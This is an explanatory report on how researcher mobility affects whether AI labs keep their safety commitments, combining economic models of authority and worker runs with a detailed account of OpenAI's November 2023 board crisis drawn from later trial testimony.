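# How researcher mobility affects whether AI labs keep their safety commitments

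## What are a lab's safety commitments, and who can make it keep them?

AI labs are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Several have promised to put safety ahead of speed or profit in certain circumstances. A safety commitment is a lab's stated promise to limit, delay, test or fund something for the sake of safety. Some labs have also given a governing body (a board, foundation or trust) the legal power to appoint or remove their leaders, partly so that this body can insist that the lab keep its promises when doing so is expensive.

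The researchers are harder to bind because relatively few people know how to train a leading model, rival labs compete hard for them, and a researcher who resigns can often start at a competitor within days. A lab's commitment therefore depends on staff who may leave within a year.

### Four kinds of commitment

Most of the commitments labs have made are founding missions, safety frameworks, resource pledges or limits on use. Who can enforce them varies a good deal from one type to another.

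A founding mission is the purpose a lab writes into its legal charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that registered its shares for sale, gives this purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these interests leaves directors wide discretion. Delaware lets stockholders with large enough holdings sue to enforce it, but not members of the public. A governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is more likely to enforce the mission. It is an independent trust whose special shares generally let it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

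Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued over its change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. In May 2026, a California jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation (Fortune, 2026). The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, defence lawyers had also argued that Musk's gifts were too unspecific to create a charitable trust, which would have tied the money to a stated purpose. The verdict didn't resolve that argument or settle whether a donor can hold a lab to its mission.

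A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards or pauses apply at each level of model capability. Anthropic issued its first in 2023 and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since narrowed that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary. The company now declines to follow its own strictest recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

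Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match their precautions, and delay until it has done so.

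Inside the company, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same risk anyway. The board also approves changes to the framework, in consultation with the Trust, so it can loosen the commitments as well as enforce them.

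Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has also had a role in enforcing safety commitments. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained that the state's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. This gives developers slightly more reason to keep their commitments than reputation alone does. The developer chooses the terms it must obey. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 duties in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. And $1 million is small compared with the stock offering that Anthropic (2026) closed in November, which was worth about $93.5 billion (1.127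 billion shares at $83 each).

In a resource pledge, a lab promises money, staff or computing power for safety work. In its framework, Anthropic pledges to "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the world's best-funded attackers, but it sets no budget for them. Anthropic (2026) reported in April, on its page of policy updates, that it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met another goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, by finishing an internal method for finding ways around its own safeguards.

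Only a lab's reputation backs promises of this sort, and the lab itself judges whether it has kept them. Anthropic does publish some of its failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline in its framework. It also lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but it was able to extend its own deadline.

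Limits on use restrict what customers or the lab itself may do with a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to stop people getting help with chemical or biological weapons. A newer limit applies to its own researchers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait as an experiment. He also disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

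A lab can cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but an outsider has no comparable power over the lab unless the lab has written the limit into the framework it must follow under state law. A governing body could replace a chief executive who dropped the 14-day wait. Otherwise, dropping it would bring only embarrassment, including among employees who joined because of promises like it.

### Formal and real authority

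Economists have a standard explanation for why a board with full legal power may still not get its way. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Owning an asset is one source of formal authority, because the owner may decide how to use it. A lab's board, acting for the company, can lock up the code, switch off the computers and forbid a release. But the company does not own its researchers. The board can dismiss them but cannot make them come to work, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which they use without having written it down.

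Aghion and Tirole's own mechanism is information. In their model a principal (a board, say) and an agent (the management) choose among projects whose value neither knows at the start. Each can spend effort on finding out. The principal's expected payoff is

U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here E is the chance that the principal learns what the projects are worth, e is the chance that the agent does, and B is the principal's profit from the project she would like best. The term α, between 0 and 1, is the share of B she can expect if the agent's preferred project is chosen, so it measures how well their aims agree. The last term, g(E), is her cost of becoming informed.

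The middle part of the formula describes the agent's real authority. When only the agent is informed, the principal approves his proposal because choosing without information would probably turn out worse. If the principal is informed with probability E = 0.3 and the agent with probability e = 0.8, the agent's choice prevails in this way 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), even though the principal could overrule him each time. Overload and urgency make this more likely, and part-time directors face both.

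Under Anthropic's framework, internal experts draft the risk reports that the board and Trust rely on, which gives those experts some control over a decision that formally belongs to others. But since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review, which gives it a source of information that the staff do not control.

The basic model leaves out quitting. The agent has no reason to quit, because no decision makes him worse off than if nothing had happened. Aghion and Tirole noted that the right to quit starts to matter once the principal's preferred project could hurt the agent badly. OpenAI's board was roughly such a principal in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

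### Exit, voice and loyalty

The classic work on quitting is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). It describes two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

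Exit affects voice in two opposing ways. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, tend to go first.

Anthropic's framework provides for voice by letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously, with a promise of protection from retaliation, and by giving at least 200 employees the full risk reports. (Until July 2026 the company had promised full reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it decided that some of the contents were too sensitive.) An employee whose report leads to no action still has the option of exit. The strength of her threat to leave depends on her outside option, the best job she could get elsewhere, counting pay, equity and the work itself. It also depends on whether she is loyal to the mission or to the chief executive.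 The two loyalties are usually compatible, but they conflict if the board decides that the chief executive has failed the mission.

### How labs pay in equity

Researchers earn much of their money as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. In an equity grant, a lab promises an employee a certain number of shares, which vest (become the employee's own) on a schedule, commonly over four years. Anyone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

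Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no open market. Some labs therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. A stock market listing lets staff sell publicly, though a lock-up usually limits how many shares insiders can sell in the first few months. According to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, wrote that roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion in total. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early joiners probably hold far more than recent ones.

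A hypothetical researcher has a grant of 40,000 Anthropic shares, vesting in equal parts over four years. At the offering price of $83, the grant is worth $3.32 million. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million, and forfeits the other 20,000. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97. At $97, the shares she would forfeit are worth $1.94 million, so leaving is $280,000 more expensive than at the offering price, and a rival that wants to hire her has to make up the difference. But selling a tenth of her vested shares would bring in $194,000, and the more she can sell, the more easily she can afford to resign, whether for a better job or on principle.

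### Three routes from mobility to a broken or kept promise

Staff mobility can affect whether a lab keeps a commitment. Staff can threaten to leave, the people who uphold the commitment can leave, and those who move to rivals can take knowledge and norms with them.

Employees can change a governing body's decision without leaving, by threatening to resign unless it changes course. The body then has to weigh its decision against the risk that the lab will have computers but nobody to run them. Such a threat can protect a safety commitment or defeat it, depending on what the employees want.

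A lab can lose the people who uphold its safety commitments without drawing much attention, because they resign one at a time, for money or out of frustration, while the commitments stay on its website. Much of a safety framework needs interpretation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, makes "judgment calls" on how to read and apply the policy, and a successor could interpret it more loosely without changing the text.

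Researchers who move also bring techniques, which help the new employer catch up, and ideas about how a lab ought to behave. Those ideas can spread through hiring even before anyone moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when recruits join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claimed that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. As Anthropic's CEO, he is not a neutral source. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) liked the mechanism but doubted that recruits' stated reasons are reliable. He suggested that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may name the practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, and so give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits.

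Researchers' moves between labs matter even more because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors can do. If departing researchers help a rival catch up, Anthropic's duty to hold back while in the lead no longer applies. If they take strong safety practices with them, and every competitor at Anthropic's level adopts them, Anthropic's duty to match those practices takes effect.

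## Why did OpenAI's board give way to its staff in November 2023?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled both. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

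On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

Most of the sworn testimony about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided why the board had dismissed Altman or whether he had misled it. Musk said he would appeal. Some of the evidence also needs careful handling, because Musk's lawyers picked many of the public documents and some witnesses have large financial stakes in OpenAI. Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year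 gathering proof* (2026).

### Five days in November

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025). He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

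The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. They gave very little warning. Court filings examined by GeekWire show that on Thursday night the board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on Friday. OpenAI's public statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but it gave no examples.

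The board had also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three more departures that night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been there for seven years; and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

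On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, and nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

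The board was also looking for alternatives. Over the weekend it discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

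On Sunday Altman returned to the company's offices, but the board refused to reinstate him. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman, and the offer was open to any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

In a letter that came out on Monday, OpenAI employees threatened a mass resignation. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the letter's terms. The signers said that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary, and that they would do so imminently unless all the directors resigned, two new independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. They also said Microsoft had assured them of a position for everyone.

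About 500 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and more than 700 had by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Sutskever also signed, threatening to leave over a dismissal he had voted for. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

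Even then the remaining directors held out, and a person with knowledge of the talks told reporters that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The board was also under pressure from outside the company. Investors were looking into legal action to force it to give way, and customers were asking Anthropic and other rivals about switching. Recruiters from competing labs were contacting OpenAI's researchers.

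By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the new board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported that he testified both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and she joined the board the following March. Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Both statements may be accurate, but the directors were choosing from names Altman had already checked with Microsoft.

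Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. He called the arrangement "bullshit" in a text to Microsoft's executives, but told them he would accept it to save the company.

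### Why the directors changed their minds

A threat to destroy the company would not necessarily have moved this board by itself. During the crisis, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in blunter words than these, that it would be consistent with the mission. In their letter, the staff repeated the remark as an accusation against the board.

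OpenAI's charter says that its primary duty is to humanity, and a board that takes this literally could decide that having no lab is better than having one it can't control. Saying so to people whose jobs were at stake was provocative, but the argument is serious. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which having no lab would be the right choice, but he was sure this wasn't such a case.

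The argument for letting OpenAI close only works if closing it would have stopped the work. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among a dozen employers, the team that built ChatGPT would have been gone. But Microsoft was offering to keep the team together under Altman, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers. The same people would have carried on similar work with no nonprofit board above them, at a company whose responsibility, Nadella testified, was to its shareholders. That was arguably worse for OpenAI's mission than having Altman back.

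Toner described the decision similarly. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it also made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The order of events supports her account, although she was explaining her own defeat and may have been more comfortable blaming Microsoft than a misjudgement of the staff. Microsoft made its offer publicly on Sunday, and the staff cited it in their letter on Monday.

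Nadella's account of his motives is different from hers but compatible with it. He said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave and he wanted to help the board get control of its staff. He also wanted to keep the researchers away from Google and Musk's company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. In his deposition, which GeekWire quoted, he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing". An offer made to limit the damage to Microsoft's investment could still give the staff more bargaining power, whether or not he intended it to.

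Sutskever's reversal mattered because his was one of only four votes and he was the one dissenting director whom the researchers knew well. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes his testimony: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He called supporting Altman's return "a Hail Mary", but didn't claim that he had come to trust Altman. The Irish Times reported that staff had put growing pressure on him all weekend, which may also have influenced him.

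Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter that says one "may" resign is much easier than resigning, and moving to Microsoft had drawbacks even for Altman's admirers. Microsoft's estimate covered pay and unvested equity, but the OpenAI shares that employees already owned would have been worth little if the company collapsed. Still, far fewer than 747 departures could have put the board in trouble. OpenAI had already lost its director of research, and losing another few dozen senior researchers could have stalled its work. Investors and Microsoft were also pressing the board, so it's impossible to say whether the staff would have won alone.

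The directors also seem to have been badly unprepared for opposition. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, found that the board had not expected it to destabilise the company. According to Good Morning America, WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

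### Why nearly everyone signed

The 97% of OpenAI's staff who signed the letter may have had several reasons, some of which had little to do with confidence in Altman as chief executive.

Loyalty to Altman was certainly one reason staff threatened to leave. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and by the weekend many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would follow. They acted out of attachment to the two men or anger at how the board had treated them. But senior researchers could expect offers from almost any lab, so their resignations don't show much about the feelings of the hundreds who signed the letter threatening to leave on Monday, when Microsoft had a job available for each of them.

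Money was another likely motive for the staff. OpenAI had a tender offer pending, and few investors would pay a high price for a lab whose chief executive had gone and whose researchers were leaving. Employees who were counting on the cash had good reason to want Altman back quickly, whatever they thought of him. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate gives an idea of how much pay and equity the staff together had at stake.

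But a financial interest in signing doesn't show that people signed because of it, and few would admit it if they had. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had been worried about losing his equity that Saturday, he said no. His own lawyer then stopped him from saying what it had been worth. At the trial he put its value at $7 billion, but that was in 2026, after OpenAI had grown much larger, so the figure doesn't show how much he stood to lose in 2023.

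The board's silence probably did it more harm than anything else within its control. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reports that staff, in their letter, accused the directors of never providing evidence for their allegations. Nadella testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from the directors either, and was left to guess that jealousy or poor communication lay behind the decision. Even an employee with no particular affection for Altman could reasonably object to a board that had thrown the company into chaos and wouldn't say why.

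According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, so it doesn't establish what either man said. Still, if such calls took place, many employees would have heard that version of events without a detailed reply to it.

The directors may have had trouble replying even if they had wanted to. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, with whom he had talked about removing Altman "for a long time". By Monday she had signed the letter, so the board's most important source was publicly demanding that it resign. Much of the memo was hearsay. Sutskever included claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, and admitted under questioning that he had taken them from Murati without checking. He hadn't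 spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. Publishing the memo might have persuaded some employees, but it would have given Altman's defenders plenty to attack.

Peer pressure is plausible but harder to demonstrate. An early count had 505 signatures out of about 700 employees, and by the end of the day all but 23 of 770 had signed. As the total rose, signing became safer and refusing more conspicuous. But the total would also have risen if people had read the letter at different times and agreed with it. The best direct report of pressure concerns Sutskever, who was a director and had far more influence over the outcome than an ordinary employee.

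The last motive was fear for the mission. One signer, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she supported Altman's reinstatement only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

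Campbell was reasoning about what her colleagues would do. If most of them were going to leave with Altman, the only choice left was between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft. Even someone who distrusted him could prefer to have him at OpenAI. If enough employees reasoned this way, nearly the whole staff could sign the letter even if support for Altman was much weaker than it appeared. Each signature would also make the mass departure look more likely, giving the next worried employee more reason to sign.

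Campbell is one witness, called by Musk's lawyers more than two years later, and others may not have shared her reasons. But Toner and Sutskever also said they backed down because the alternative looked worse, and neither mentioned renewed trust in Altman. Loyalty seems the best explanation for the first resignations, but it probably explains the 747 signatures only in combination with Microsoft's offer and the board's failure to explain itself.

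Campbell was uneasy about the result and told the jury that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". OpenAI did add a safety researcher, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, to the board in August 2024. Kolter testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

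### Did the staff overrule a safety decision?

In a common account, a cautious board tried to slow down a commercially minded chief executive, and employees with shares to sell stopped the board. Early press reports encouraged this reading. Hetzner and Ivanova repeated anonymous claims, first made to Bloomberg, that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm to the public.

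The official explanations contradict the claim that the board dismissed Altman over safety. The board's statement was about candour. Shear, when he became interim chief executive, denied that the directors had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of WilmerHale's review, the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

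These denials deserve some weight, especially because WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. But Shear was not at OpenAI when the directors voted, and Taylor and Summers, who hired WilmerHale, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

In their own evidence, the directors also raised safety, though usually through concerns about Altman's honesty. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. In his report, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed human abilities in every area). He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not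 conducive to any grand goal", and included safe AI among those goals.

Murati said in a deposition that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the normal safety procedures, Futurism reported. Sutskever appears to have made the same complaint in his memo, which had a section on Altman "lying" to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that examined models before release. The model was GPT-4 Turbo.

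Sutskever's evidence on this point is weak. He had never asked Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's account is stronger because she was describing her own conversation. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

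David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said that a board couldn't accept the conduct Murati described even if the model turned out to be safe. His argument is persuasive despite the payment, because OpenAI's outside directors were part-time and learned most of what they knew about the company from its managers. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. (Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed it about that release.) If the chief executive was also giving false accounts of safety reviews, the directors had no dependable way to know whether the reviews had happened.

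McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" just when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority but were poorly informed, and they had come to believe that the CEO, whom they relied on for information, was misleading them. The power to dismiss him was one of the few they could use without his help.

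On this evidence, the staff overturned the directors' judgement that they could no longer rely on Altman to tell them the truth, including about safety. They did not overturn any particular safety commitment, because the board was not trying to delay a model or enforce a written limit. But a board that can't rely on its chief executive to tell it the truth will struggle to enforce any commitment. Many of the employees who signed the letter may not have realised that this was at stake, because the board had told them little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

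## When can a threat of mass resignation overrule a board?

OpenAI's directors gave way without finding out how many employees would have left. The employees didn't know either, because each person's decision depended partly on what the others did. The power of a mass resignation threat depends on how many colleagues staff expect to leave, and on whether the board expects enough departures to wreck the lab.

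### Why staff tend to stay together or leave together

An employee who signs a letter threatening to resign can still decide to stay if the board refuses the letter's demands. If she resigns, she gives up her unvested equity and a project she knows well, and she may end up somewhere worse.

A researcher loses less by resigning if her colleagues leave too. If she leaves alone, the lab carries on without her and she is a newcomer somewhere else. But once most of her team has left, staying means keeping a different and probably worse job, at a company whose shares are losing value.

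Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025), in *Worker Runs*, built a formal model of this problem. A company hires N workers who are hard to replace. Partway through a project, they learn how well it is going, and all of them decide at the same time whether to stay or take an outside offer worth w. Anyone who leaves forfeits her pay from the project. If that pay depends on the project's success, a worker's expected pay, W(n), rises with n, the number who stay. The interesting case is

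W(N) ≥ w > W(1)

Suppose the outside offer is better than W(1), the value of staying alone, but no better than W(N), the value of staying when everyone else stays. Then there are two stable outcomes, everyone staying and everyone leaving, because in either one no worker could do better by changing only her own decision. If the offer is worse than W(1), everyone stays regardless of what the others do, and if it is better than W(N), everyone leaves.

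Hoffmann and Vladimirov call the bad outcome a worker run, by analogy with a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect other depositors to do the same. A run can happen at a basically healthy company, even though the workers would have been at least as well off if they had all stayed. Their main example is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which lost many bankers in 2021 after two of its clients collapsed, including some from divisions that had nothing to do with the losses.

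AI labs rely on small teams of people who are hard to replace, and much of the pay is in equity. Both features make labs more prone to runs, in which employees leave because others are leaving. Vladimirov argues in *Financing Skilled Labor* that equity raises this risk because it makes each worker's pay depend on whether the others stay.

A lab may be even less stable than the model suggests. Hoffmann and Vladimirov assume that the outside offer is worth the same however many people take it. But a researcher who moves with her whole team keeps her collaborators, so the new job also gets better as more colleagues choose it.

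Suppose a researcher values her job at 100 if all her colleagues stay and at 20 if they all leave. A job elsewhere is worth 40 to her if she goes alone and 60 if everyone comes too. If these values change linearly with the share of colleagues who leave, the two jobs are equally attractive when 60% leave. She stays if she expects fewer to leave, and leaves if she expects more.

Suppose a rival offers to match everyone's pay and equity, which adds 30 to the value of leaving. The tipping point falls to 30%, so it takes half as many departures as before to make her go. She would still rather everyone stayed (100) than everyone moved (90).

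A public letter matters because it changes what employees expect their colleagues to do. At OpenAI, 97% of the staff signed one. If only a third of the signers had meant to leave, that would have been 32% of the staff, just past the tipping point in this example. The others might then have followed, including those who had signed without intending to leave.

Ordinary resignations spread much less than this. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers in which a first resignation from a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of another. Some of that association may reflect bad managers or falling pay, which affect the whole team. A mass walkout probably needs a shock that everyone notices at once and somewhere for everyone to go.

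### What Microsoft's $25 billion would have bought

Compensating employees for what they would lose by leaving can be very expensive. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate averaged roughly $32 million per employee, though that figure was not an offer. To break even, a senior researcher with a large equity grant would have needed far more, and a recent hire in an administrative job far less.

Few companies could afford to hire OpenAI's staff, but doing so would have cost much less than buying the company. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft's estimate for hiring the staff was about 29% of that, and Microsoft already had a licence to the technology. A rival that only wanted to cripple the lab could have hired fifty senior researchers, at three times the average cost per employee,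 for just under $5 billion.

A pending share sale normally gives employees a good reason to stay, at least until they are paid. But Fortune judged that OpenAI's sale was "as good as dead" without Altman, so the prospect of a payout gave staff little reason to side with the board.

### When a board should hold out

A board facing a mass resignation threat can concede or hold out. Let C be the value to its mission of conceding. If the board holds out and the staff stay, the result is worth H, and if it holds out and loses them, the result is worth L. With q as the chance of a walkout, holding out is the better choice when

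(1 − q)H + qL > C

which is the same as

q < (H − C) / (H − L)

This assumes that H > C > L. The right-hand side is the board's threshold, the highest chance of a walkout at which it should still refuse. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | H | C | L | Hold out if the chance of a walkout is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff would all move to one rival | 100 | 60 | 10 | 44% |
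| Staff would scatter among many employers | 100 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| One rival, but the board can get a compromise | 100 | 75 | 10 | 28% |
| One rival, and conceding would invite more threats | 100 | 45 | 10 | 61% |
| One rival, and the lab is already damaged | 80 | 60 | 10 | 29% |

The first two rows differ only in L. Scattering hurts the lab badly but also slows its most dangerous work, which would continue if the staff all moved to one rival. Suppose the chance of a walkout is 50% in both cases. Holding out is then worth 70 if the staff would scatter, which is better than conceding, and 55 if they would move together, which is worse.

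A ready destination also makes employees more willing to leave. It therefore weakens the board in two ways, by making a walkout more likely and by lowering the highest chance of a walkout that the board can accept. Toner's testimony about Microsoft's offer covers both effects.

Her remark during the crisis that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission implies that L might be higher than C. If it is, the board should hold out even if it is certain that everyone will leave. Microsoft's offer lowered L, which made that position much harder to defend.

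Nadella seems to have understood the difference between the two kinds of walkout, though he was thinking of Microsoft's interests. He testified that he didn't want OpenAI's employees "to get picked off by these recruiters", Luciano-Adams reported. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was among those pursuing OpenAI's staff, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

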